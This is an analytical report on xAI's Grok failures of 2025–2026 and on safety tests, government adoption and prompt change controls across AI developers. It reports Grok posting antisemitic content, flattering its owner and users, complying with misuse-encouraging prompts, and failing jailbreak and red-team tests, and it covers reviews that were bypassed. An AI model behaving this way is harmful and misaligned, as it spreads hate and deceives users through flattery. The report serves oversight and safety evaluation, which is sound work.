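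The two bias figures aren't comparable either. For Grok 4.5, xAI also counted answers in which the model gave an opinion when it should have stayed neutral. The model was also not yet available on X or in the consumer apps, so the 20.4 per cent describes a product for programmers and offices. The bias test was gone again a month later. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) introduces its behaviour tests as covering "reliability, neutrality, and controllability", but the two that follow measure only honesty and sycophancy.

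Meanwhile, Musk was using Grok's politics as a selling point. In a post quoted by the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, he wrote "Grok 4.20 is BASED" and praised it as the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok took one side on that question, and some of its rivals took the other. The Grok 4.20 model card, which xAI published about a month later, includes no test of political bias.

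xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the result most relevant to the 2025 incidents. The company used an automated tool that puts a model in detailed scenarios to try to draw out bad behaviour. In one set of scenarios, where the system prompt itself encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied 32 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4 and 20 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI called the higher rate a side effect of making the model better at following system prompts.

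That explanation makes sense. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is also more likely to follow bad ones, and xAI blamed bad instructions for both 2025 incidents. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the figure. But by this measure, Grok had become more vulnerable to faulty prompts since the incidents, and xAI still had not published rules for checking them.

In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI promises a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year, and smaller tests at moments such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. The examples don't include a change to a system prompt.

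xAI also removed the two numerical conditions of August 2025 from the framework. In the Grok 4.6 card, it nevertheless says that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Readers can't check this because the framework no longer gives any figures.

### Falling grades

xAI's grade from the Future of Life Institute fell overall while the company was publishing more. The institute gave it a D- in 2024, according to a United Nations University article, and a D in the winter of 2025, when Fortune (2025) listed it fourth of eight companies. In July 2026 it got an F, scoring 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and ranked seventh of nine.

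For the latest edition, seven researchers and governance experts marked the companies in six categories, NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports. The scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives xAI these grades:

- D for safety frameworks and for information sharing
- D- for risk assessment
- F for current harms, for existential safety, and for governance and accountability

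xAI's two Ds were in the areas where it had published the most. The new documents may therefore have kept the overall grade from being even lower, but the panel clearly remained unconvinced that Grok was safe in use.

These grades are judgements rather than measurements, and xAI's may have been lowered by its failure to answer the institute's survey for this edition. Existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans, hardly distinguishes xAI from its competitors, since six of the nine companies failed it and none scored above a D+. The F for current harms distinguishes xAI more, because only Mistral also received one.

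### Later failures

The Grok bot on X embarrassed xAI again in November 2025 by praising Musk in absurd terms. A few days earlier, xAI had reported in the Grok 4.1 model card that sycophancy had risen from 7 per cent for Grok 4 to 19 or 23 per cent, depending on the version. A more sycophantic model would fit Musk's claim that users had led the bot into praising him. If users did lead it, the episode would be similar to the July incident, but milder. However, the test measures whether a model accepts a user's wrong answer to a factual question, not whether it flatters its owner. xAI also mentions only the web and mobile apps as places to use Grok 4.1, so the bot may have been running a different model.

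As far as outsiders can tell, the sexualised images of January 2026 had a different kind of cause. Two months earlier, xAI had published a rule telling Grok to "assume good intent". If that rule contributed, the fault lay in a policy xAI had openly chosen, rather than in a secret edit or forgotten code. In both this scandal and the July incident, a tool that anyone on X could use had weak safeguards.

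xAI's cards would not have warned anyone. The company had listed filters against child sexual abuse material since August 2025, but the refusal tests it reported were about how Grok answers in text. In the card of April 2026, three months after the scandal, xAI mentions that Grok can generate images on X and gives no results for them. It first reported a separate child-safety score in July 2026, with no harmful requests granted. That may have been a response to the scandal, but the score was for Grok 4.5, which works mainly in text.

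Staff also left xAI in February 2026, the month SpaceX acquired it. The cause of these departures is unclear, unlike that of the 2025 departures. People may leave a company because they have lost confidence in its safety work, but a takeover gives them many other reasons to go.

### Did the criticism cause the changes?

xAI gives legal reasons for the changes in its later frameworks. It says the December 2025 version complies with California's transparency law. In that version, it replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, which began at more than a hundred deaths, with the law's, which begins at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. For the June 2026 version, it took its list of risks from a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. xAI would probably have made these changes even if Grok had never called itself MechaHitler.

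It is harder to tell why xAI published the August 2025 documents. The timing is consistent with a response to the criticism, and the model card covers several things Boaz Barak had said were missing, including dangerous-capability evaluations and refusals of harmful requests. But xAI had promised the framework in February and was already late with it in May. It was also trying to sell Grok to the US government and businesses, and it noted in the card that the results applied to versions on sale in the EU. It did not mention its critics or the July incident.

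The criticism probably led xAI to publish the model card sooner, though this is a guess based on the timing. The launch of Grok 4.5 without a card counts somewhat against it, because if public embarrassment had moved xAI in 2025, the company would probably have had its next flagship's card ready at launch.

Customers' needs explain xAI's later model cards at least as well as the criticism does. Microsoft's catalogue page for Grok 4 refers buyers to xAI's card for details of its tests, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page, which gives a release date of 21 August 2026, also links to a card. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the document's main purpose was to detail what the model can do, and much of the card compares Grok with rival models at coding, office work and engineering.

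The clearest case of criticism leading to a change was a small one. xAI changed Grok's prompts on 15 July 2025 and said it had done so to fix faults that ordinary users had found in Grok 4.

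## How did Microsoft and US agencies taking up Grok respond?

Microsoft, the Defense Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, were all doing business with xAI or about to when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. All three later offered Grok to customers or staff. Microsoft tested Grok 4 before offering it and published its main findings. An unnamed official said the GSA also tested it, but the agency released no results. The Defense Department announced its contract six days after the posts, and its public announcements contain no safety results.

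### Grok 3 on Azure

Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through Azure AI Foundry, a catalogue in its cloud service. It added Grok 3 on 19 May 2025, five days after the "white genocide" replies. In *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), Microsoft told customers they could filter the model's output for hate, violence and sexual content, and choose how strict the filter should be. The announcement has no warning specific to Grok and doesn't mention the replies. At the launch, Musk joined Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a friendly conversation during Nadella's conference speech.

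There is no public evidence that the May incident slowed Microsoft down. The company had a fair reason not to worry much, because xAI had blamed the incident on an edit to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. That edit would not have affected Azure customers, who write their own instructions for the model.

### The slower release of Grok 4

Microsoft was more careful with the next model, Grok 4, according to Tom Warren's article in The Verge on 7 August 2025, *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Warren reported that Microsoft had been preparing to launch Grok 4 on Azure when the pro-Hitler posts caused alarm inside the company. Its testers spent July red-teaming the model, and one source described some of their early reports as "very ugly". Microsoft was working on a private preview for a handful of customers rather than a full launch.

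All of this comes from unnamed sources. Microsoft refused to give Warren a statement that he could attribute to a named spokesperson.

Microsoft opened Grok 4 to Azure customers on 29 September 2025, just under twelve weeks after xAI launched it. Grok 3 had taken about three months to arrive, so the dates alone don't show a delay. The evidence for one comes from Warren's sources, who said that Microsoft had been about to launch Grok 4. Warren also notes that Microsoft releases most new OpenAI models on Azure as soon as they come out.

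Microsoft confirmed in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that it had worked with xAI over "the last month" and put Grok 4 through safety tests and compliance checks. It did not mention the July posts. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* assumed that the posts contributed to Microsoft's caution, which is likely. But even without the scandal on X, Microsoft's testers would probably have found the weak safeguards that the LessWrong test exposed, and poor test results alone could have delayed the release.

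### Microsoft's warnings

Microsoft wrote on its catalogue page for Grok 4 that, in its evaluations, the model was "less aligned" than others it had tested and sold directly through Azure. It said Grok 4 carried a higher risk of producing harmful content, scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests, and might be more likely than other models to produce explicit material.

Microsoft wrote that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and told customers to give it safety instructions, use Azure's content filter, and run their own evaluations before putting it into a live product. The filter, which had been optional for Grok 3, was on by default for Grok 4, but Microsoft warned that it might not cover every kind of harm.

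The catalogue page also refers customers to safety benchmark scores. It does not include the red-team reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers got Grok 4 to produce antisemitic material or what Warren's source found so ugly.

Microsoft's warnings were more prominent for some versions of Grok than for others. Four days before releasing Grok 4, Microsoft offered a preview of two faster and cheaper models. *Announcing the Grok 4 Fast Models from xAI* (Moneypenny, 2025) recommended them for uses including customer-facing chatbots, without any warning about their behaviour.

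In February 2026, Microsoft made Grok 4 "generally available", meaning ready for customers to use at scale, and introduced Grok 4.1 Fast. The announcement, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026), said that Microsoft's tests had again pointed to greater risks than with other models on Azure. This time, Microsoft added its own safety prompt, which customers cannot turn off.

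xAI also relied heavily on a system prompt to keep Grok safe, as it had written in its Grok 4 model card. Microsoft's version has the advantage that a customer can't remove it by accident or on purpose. However, the post doesn't give the wording or say how Microsoft tests changes to it, so Azure customers have to trust Microsoft much as users of the bot have to trust xAI.

### The GSA's dropped deal

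In 2025 the GSA was arranging for AI companies to offer their products to the government almost free. FedScoop's article *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, which gives the fullest account of what followed, cites a source who said the agency met xAI on 4 June. Some GSA staff seem to have had doubts even then. According to The Independent, an employee told Wired that staff kept asking "Are you sure?" and were told "we gotta have Grok".

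Wired reported in August that the planned deal had collapsed after the July incident. This is the clearest claim that xAI lost a customer because of the posts, but it relies on two unnamed sources who, as FedScoop noted, said they "believed" the posts were the reason.

The collapse didn't last long. According to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of a later Wired report, GSA leaders emailed staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's purchasing list as soon as possible. Grok 3 and Grok 4 then appeared on the GSA's shopping site through a reseller. If the summary is accurate, the GSA's testers were under pressure to clear a product the White House had already chosen.

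On 25 September the GSA (2025) announced an agreement with xAI that let any federal agency use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast until March 2027 for 42 cents, with xAI engineers to help set up the models. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging each agency a dollar for a year. The GSA's announcement doesn't mention safety testing.

The only known account of the tests comes from an unnamed GSA official, who told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias, tried to reproduce the reported problems, and looked for their root cause. The office of the GSA's chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines.

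FedScoop does not report whether the team reproduced the posts. A failure to reproduce them would be only mildly reassuring because, if xAI's account of the July incident is right, testing the model without the retired instructions would not have recreated the fault. The team could have used the lines xAI quoted in its apology and some of the threads from 8 July, but the official didn't describe the method.

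### "Unsafe compliance"

The GSA also runs USAi, a website where federal employees can try models from different companies. Grok was not on it when the 42-cent deal was announced. The month before, a spokesperson had told FedScoop that nobody should read a model's absence as a final decision.

Grok was still missing five months later, largely because of safety concerns, according to unnamed people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Officials had by then received orders to put xAI's logo on the site. They did so, but visitors could not use Grok.

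The newspaper also quoted an internal GSA report, which found that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. This meant that Grok complied too readily with requests when used without added filters or safety instructions. The GSA also considered it too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, according to Futurism's summary of the newspaper's reporting.

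This closely matches Microsoft's findings, and the two organisations had no obvious reason to agree unless they were right. Neither finding is specifically about antisemitism, though both fit Musk's complaint in July that Grok was too compliant.

The report is hard to reconcile with the GSA's decision to approve Grok 4, unless the agency expected every buyer to add its own safeguards. Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing, defended the decision on the record, saying that the agency rigorously evaluates advanced models, had followed its procedures with xAI, and would keep Grok on its purchasing list. A June 2026 copy of the GSA's purchasing page still lists Grok for 42 cents.

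Few agencies seem to have used Grok much. A Reuters investigation in May 2026, as reported by The American Bazaar, found it in only three of more than 400 documented federal uses of AI in 2025. This doesn't show that agencies avoided Grok because of its behaviour, since the cheap deal was available for only the last three months of that year and xAI's competitors had got into government earlier.

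### The Defense Department's contract

The Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, and actual spending could be lower. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that on the same day xAI launched a division to sell Grok to the government.

The department probably chose xAI shortly before the posts appeared. A former Pentagon employee told NBC News that the plan had not included Grok as recently as March (*Musk's xAI was a late addition*).

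Some officials were wary of Grok before either 2025 incident. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that the CDAO had declined to use it under President Biden, partly because its safeguards were weak and xAI had not done enough red-teaming. They also said that the National Security Agency, in a classified review of several models in November 2024, had found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Anthropic's Claude.

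Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, challenged xAI's defense contract in September 2025. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), a press article that her office republished, reports that she cited Grok's antisemitic posts as a key concern. She asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three and who would be accountable if Grok failed. Senator Warren's office (2025) added that xAI might gain access to sensitive government data and that Musk might be profiting improperly from his time in government. Several other Democrats had raised concerns with the GSA.

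The Department of Defense went ahead with Grok, agreeing in December to put it on GenAI.mil, the website where its staff use commercial chatbots. (The department now calls itself the Department of War, though only Congress can change its legal name.) *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* said staff would also get "real-time global insights" from X. The department presented the connection to X as an advantage, although, according to xAI, extremist posts there had contributed to the July incident.

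### From classified systems to GenAI.mil

By February 2026 the department had reportedly also agreed to use Grok in classified systems. It wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use of their models. xAI accepted, but Anthropic refused because it wanted stricter limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department therefore had a strong reason to prefer Grok, regardless of its testers' opinions.

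The department's own specialists had doubts. Matthew Johnson, its chief of responsible AI, resigned that month, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to unnamed people cited by the Journal. His team had circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. When the Journal contacted Johnson, he did not confirm this and pointed the newspaper to a post praising his team. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

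Some officials also saw a use for Grok's looseness. They found it good at imitating an adversary, which is helpful in war games.

Senator Warren wrote again in March, mentioning the antisemitic posts only briefly and focusing on whether Grok might leak secrets or be vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on (Warren, 2026). She asked whether Grok had gone through the testing and evaluation she called typical of the department's other purchases and, if so, what the testing involved.

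Grok arrived on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that it would go live that month (Air University, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The seven-month delay probably had little to do with Grok's behaviour, because ChatGPT joined the site on the same day. Officials had promised both models soon after the site opened in December (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

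The Department of War said in its launch announcement that Grok was accredited at Impact Level 5, which allows staff to use it with sensitive but unclassified information. The accreditation covers how securely a cloud service stores and handles data, not whether the chatbot is biased or produces hateful answers. The announcement includes no results from tests for either problem.

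## Which controls could have caught these failures?

Stricter control over who can edit Grok's prompt would probably have prevented the failures of February and May 2025, but not the one in July. xAI traced the July failure to a software update rather than an unauthorised edit, so realistic tests and quicker monitoring would have helped more. Rival researchers most wanted a system card for Grok 4, but it would not have directly caught any of the three failures.

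These are judgements about a process that xAI has never published, so they depend on the company's own descriptions of what went wrong.

### What prompt change control involves

Prompt change control means the checks a change to a system prompt must pass before and after it reaches users. Most of these checks come from ordinary software engineering. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to releasing software safely, says that most incidents at the company start when staff release new software or configuration. A system prompt is like configuration because editing it changes what a program does without changing the program itself.

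The simplest check is to have someone other than the author read and approve a change before it goes live. xAI had such a rule in May, but the company said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online that someone had "circumvented" it.

Access limits make the rule hard to evade. No employee can write directly to the live prompt, and the release software accepts only changes with a recorded approval. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends such access controls so that every edit is authorised and traceable. It also recommends changelogs and tools that highlight changes.

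Automated tests can ask the old and new versions of a model the same fixed set of questions and compare their answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a "frozen" set whenever the prompt, the model or the document retrieval method changes. The test looks for problems such as weaker refusals or more bias, so the answers don't have to match word for word. The set also includes past failures, which for Grok would have meant adding questions about the Holocaust after May.

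Developers can then release the change to a small share of traffic, called a canary, and compare it with the rest. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20 per cent of the requests it receives but handles only 5 per cent of traffic, so 1 per cent of all requests fail.

Live monitoring means having people or software check answers as the bot posts them. Fast rollback means restoring the previous version as soon as something looks wrong, without waiting to find the cause.

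*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to test every prompt change, release it to 5–10 per cent of traffic, monitor it for 24 to 48 hours, and roll back immediately if results get worse. The faulty July update was live for 16 hours, so the whole incident would have fallen within this trial period, and the old version would still have written at least 90 per cent of replies.

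These controls also delay repairs. On 15 July, xAI changed a prompt to stop Grok 4 from giving its surname as "Hitler". A two-day trial of that change would have left most users with the fault for two more days. A developer therefore needs a faster process for urgent fixes, but staff in a hurry will be tempted to use it for changes that aren't urgent.

### The three incidents

The ratings in the table are based on three assumptions: xAI's explanations are true, the tests use ordinary questions rather than hostile threads, and nobody can skip the tests or the staged release. Each control is rated separately, except that access limits work only if there is an approval rule for them to enforce. "Stopped" means that few or no users would have seen the fault, "shortened" means that there would have been fewer bad replies, and "missed" means that the control would have made little difference.

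| Control | February: line protecting Musk and Trump | May: "white genocide" edit | July: retired instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | Stopped | Missed (bypassed) | Missed |
| Access limits | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| Automated tests, ordinary questions | Missed | Stopped | Missed |
| Small share of traffic first | Missed | Shortened | Shortened |
| Live monitoring | Missed | Shortened | Shortened |
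| Fast rollback | Shortened | Shortened | Shortened |

An approval requirement was most likely to catch the February failure because, by Igor Babuschkin's account, the employee changed Grok's system prompt without asking anyone. A colleague would probably have objected to an instruction that shielded the company's owner, if they were willing to speak up. Tests and monitoring were less likely to catch the change, since Grok's answers looked normal unless someone asked who spread misinformation.

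Access limits would have helped most in May, unless the person behind the edit was senior enough to order someone to approve it. xAI has not said who that person was. An article from MLOps Community, a network of machine-learning engineers, recommended treating prompts like models, releasing them progressively and using measurements to decide when to roll back. That is good advice, but someone who can skip review can also skip a staged release unless the same software enforces both. Ordinary test questions would have been a good way to catch this failure, because Grok was bringing up South Africa in conversations about baseball.

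The July fault was harder for a reviewer to spot. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that an update to the bot's "integration layer" had "inadvertently activated" the old instructions, according to Jewish Insider. A reviewer might have seen only a few lines of code, with no sign of the text they would bring back, and good engineers miss such things. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about faults in its programming tool in 2026, describes a bug that passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

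xAI could have prevented the July fault more reliably by deleting the instructions when it retired them. It has since removed them and "refactored the entire system", according to the statement quoted by Engadget. It could also compare the complete text that reaches the model before and after each update, which would have shown the old instructions reappearing. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built around language models, says that changes to the surrounding code, and to the tools that process inputs and outputs, can alter a system's behaviour just as a new prompt can. A rule that required tests only for prompt edits would have let the July update through.

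A filter that checks each reply before the bot posts it would work regardless of what caused the reply. The Grok account said on 8 July that xAI had taken action to block hate speech this way. Such a filter should easily have caught praise of Hitler, but many of the May replies would have passed because they were irrelevant rather than hateful.

### How many replies must a test read?

Suppose a bad change affects a share *p* of replies. The chance that one randomly chosen reply is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all fine is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad reply, that figure must fall to 0.05:

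n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

These rates are illustrative, with *n* rounded up:

| Share of replies affected | Replies to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Nobody outside xAI knows the true rate of bad replies in July, but public figures allow a rough estimate. Sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that Grok answered about 62 per cent of such posts over three months. At that rate, Grok would have posted about 26,000 replies an hour that week, and 100 bad ones would be roughly 0.4 per cent of an hour's replies.

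The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because it compares August's traffic with what was probably one of the worst hours in July and counts only one trope. Still, it suggests the sample would have been manageable. A canary with 5 per cent of August's traffic would write about 1,300 replies an hour, so it would reach 748 replies in a little over half an hour.

The checker also has to recognise a bad reply. Grok's phrase "every damn time", attached to a Jewish surname, looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the meme. The Anti-Defamation League urged developers that week to employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language, which would help checkers recognise such phrases. A checker who recognises only half of the bad replies needs to read about twice as many replies to find the same number of bad ones.

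A bigger problem is that the formula works only if the test questions resemble the posts Grok replies to on X. In July, xAI blamed instructions that made Grok copy the tone of a thread. A test question about baseball has no hateful tone to copy, so the fault might never appear, and asking 10,000 such questions would be hardly better than asking 100.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 2 per cent of threads are hostile and that the fault spoils one in five replies in those threads and none elsewhere. Then 0.4 per cent of all replies are bad, and a random sample needs 748 replies for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. A test set of only hostile threads needs 14. xAI could have built such a set from the provocations that trolls were already posting.

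A canary on X would work better if xAI assigned whole threads, rather than individual replies, to the old or new version. Each bad reply in July became part of the thread for the next one. If the new version wrote a random 5 per cent of replies, the old version would write most of Grok's replies in every thread and the escalation might never start. Google warns that a faulty canary can also affect the group it is being compared with, which is a risk here because the Grok bot can search X and read its own posts.

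### The case for and against system cards

Senator Hickenlooper's office announced the lawmakers' letter by describing Grok's antisemitic posts and then criticizing xAI for launching Grok 4 without documenting its safety tests. Both criticisms were fair, but the missing document had little to do with the posts. A model card for Grok 4 would have covered the wrong model, and even an excellent one for Grok 3 would have been out of date, because the July update changed the text fed to Grok 3 months after its release.

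Developers that publish cards also release bad changes, as OpenAI did with its over-flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that results from the company's standard tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so a bigger sample would not have helped.

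The argument for system cards is that a company that has what it needs to produce a good one, such as test questions, people who can judge the answers and managers willing to delay a launch, can fairly easily run the same tests on later changes. OpenAI's testers did at least notice something before the launch. The company changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, two days after completing the rollout, and then took about 24 hours to restore the old model.

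Model testing would matter more if the model was partly to blame in July. Lim denied this and said that xAI had not altered the model's training. But on 12 July Musk wrote that his team had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", and that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model (Wendling, 2025, *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism*). His remark is vague, and he may have been thinking of Grok's politics in general. If he was right, controlling changes to the prompt would fix only part of the problem, and testing how readily the model copies hateful posts would help to find the rest.

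The testing practices behind system cards might have made the July failure less likely, but only if xAI had applied them to updates and to the bot on X. OpenAI's experience shows that good general tests can miss a critical behaviour. If xAI could have adopted only one measure before July, testing the whole bot on hostile threads before each update would have been much more useful than publishing a system card.

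### What July implies about the promises of May

xAI may have kept its May promise to prevent unreviewed prompt edits, since the July update changed software rather than the prompt file, and somebody may well have reviewed it. But the promise was too narrow, because text that reaches the model has the same effect whichever file it comes from. Musk himself described the fault on 10 July as a "system prompt regression".

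The lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had introduced since May, and whether its tests had given any warning before the updates of 14 May and 4 July. In an August letter replying to a different group, Lim claimed that xAI carried out "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. Either the evaluations before the July update missed the fault, or xAI didn't run them and her claim was wrong. She also called the update "unintended", so perhaps nobody expected it to change the bot's behaviour and nobody ordered a test. She said xAI had since added more testing before releases, but Jewish Insider didn't specify what the tests cover in its account of the letter.

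Round-the-clock monitoring looks like a weaker control, because the faulty update ran overnight before xAI noticed any bad replies, though there may have been few to notice in those hours. User complaints would not have helped much either, because Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days.

xAI then took at least three hours, from some point in the morning until 3:13 p.m., to switch the bot off. It spent some of that time investigating, but it didn't need to know which lines were responsible before undoing the previous night's update or pausing the bot. The company had also edited the published prompt that weekend, so staff may have suspected the wrong change, but pausing the bot would have worked in either case.

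Monitoring can be difficult when a fault is subtle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that early reports of worse answers from Claude were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. That reasonably explains a slow response to slightly worse answers, but not to a bot recommending Hitler. After July, xAI said it had added "observability systems", tools that let staff see what software is doing as it runs. This suggests that the monitoring it had promised in May was incomplete or not good enough.

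## Did other developers review their own system-prompt controls?

There is no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft reviewed its system-prompt controls because of what happened to Grok. The closest thing to a review came in April 2026, when Anthropic tightened the rules for editing its programming tool's prompt, but it did so because of its own mistake. Any of the five could have reviewed its controls privately.

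### Why Grok's failures concerned its rivals

xAI's competitors also steered their chatbots with system prompts in 2025, so one bad edit could have reached all their users almost at once. Two things about Grok were unusual. Its bot read posts on X, some of them hateful, and answered in public, and its owner regularly published strong opinions that employees might have wanted the bot to share.

A bad system-prompt edit to ChatGPT or Claude would do most of its damage in private conversations, so it would cause less of a scandal. It might also last longer. People noticed within hours that Grok kept bringing up South Africa, partly because they could see its replies to other users.

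After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT more flattering, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night. It said the edit reduced much of the harm before it had finished restoring the old model. That was a sensible use of the prompt, but a careless or malicious employee could do a lot of damage the same way unless the company's rules or software blocked it.

Four kinds of evidence would show that a company had reviewed its own system-prompt controls: a statement naming the Grok incidents, a new procedure for approving or releasing prompt edits, a new test that edits must pass, or a report from an outside auditor. A published prompt is weaker evidence because it shows what the company wants from its chatbot but not who can change the text. Criticism of xAI isn't evidence of a review. When Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticized xAI in July 2025, they wrote about its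 missing safety documents, not about how their own employers edit prompts.

### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its reforms on 2 May 2025, twelve days before the "white genocide" replies, so Grok can't have caused them.

The flattery was also a different sort of fault, because it came from training rather than from the prompt. OpenAI had started rewarding the model partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

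Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to treat those problems, and personality problems, as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to tell users about small changes as well as big ones.

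All of this is about launching models. OpenAI wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which could cover a prompt edit, but it did not say so. It also did not say what checks the Sunday-night edit had passed. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed refining system prompts among the remedies, so the company was planning more prompt edits without explaining who would check them.

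OpenAI has another protection that might limit the damage from a bad edit. Its Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 comparison, a few "root" rules outrank anything in a system message. A model that had learned this ranking properly should ignore a prompt telling it to break one. But OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, a year before the incidents. It issued three new versions between September and December 2025, though their dates don't show a link to Grok.

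### Anthropic

Of the five, only Anthropic is known to have published new rules for prompt edits. On 16 April 2026 it released a new system prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool. The prompt limited Claude to 25 words between uses of a software tool and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, and several weeks of internal testing had found no problem.

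Meanwhile, users had been complaining that Claude's work was getting worse. While investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. In one test, two models performed 3 per cent worse. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after introducing it.

Anthropic then promised "tighter controls on system prompt changes":

- It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every edit to Claude Code's prompt.
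- It will keep checking the effect of individual lines.
- It has built tools that make edits easier to review and audit.
- If an edit might make Claude less capable, it will also run the edit for a trial period, test it more widely and release it gradually.

Anthropic changed a procedure and introduced a new test, which are two of the four kinds of evidence. Several of its measures would have shortened Grok's incidents. But its response came nine months after Grok's July incident, and it blames three faults of its own without mentioning Grok.

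The promises also cover Claude Code but not the Claude chat apps, which are much closer to Grok. The extra precautions apply to edits that might make the model less intelligent, and an instruction to slant political answers might not affect its results on a programming test. Anthropic doesn't say who is allowed to edit the prompt or whether a second person has to approve edits. Editing access and approval were the weak points in Grok's February and May incidents.

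Anthropic began publishing its system prompts before the Grok incidents. It released the Claude 3 prompt as a one-off in March 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, and has regularly published the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024. By June 2026, the institute listed prompts for 13 models, with 25 updates in total.

The two known gaps were Claude's tool descriptions and its API for programmers. The API gap may be smaller than it looks because Anthropic may not add a system prompt there, though it has not confirmed this.

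Anthropic has since disclosed a third gap. According to *System prompts*, the page that introduces its collection, Anthropic publishes one version of each current model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use versions that it does not publish. An earlier edition of the page did not mention other versions. Anthropic may have started using several versions since then, or it may already have been using them and decided to be more candid.

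This gap matters for the comparison with Grok because a chatbot that searches the web takes in text written by strangers, and such text contributed to Grok's extremist outputs. Anthropic's page does not show the full instructions Claude receives when it searches the web.

In January 2026, Anthropic also rewrote Claude's constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Claude may refuse instructions that are morally abhorrent or seek illegitimate power, even from Anthropic. If the training works, Claude could resist some of the instructions a rogue employee might write in a prompt. The training would be less useful against an instruction that only biases Claude's answers. The summary gives no sign that Anthropic had Grok in mind.

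### Google, Meta and Microsoft

There is less evidence on Google and Meta, and most of it comes from the Future of Life Institute, which looks at what companies disclose and might not notice a change in internal procedure.

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for handling severe risks. The institute lists additions on manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but no rule about prompt edits. The institute could not work out which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

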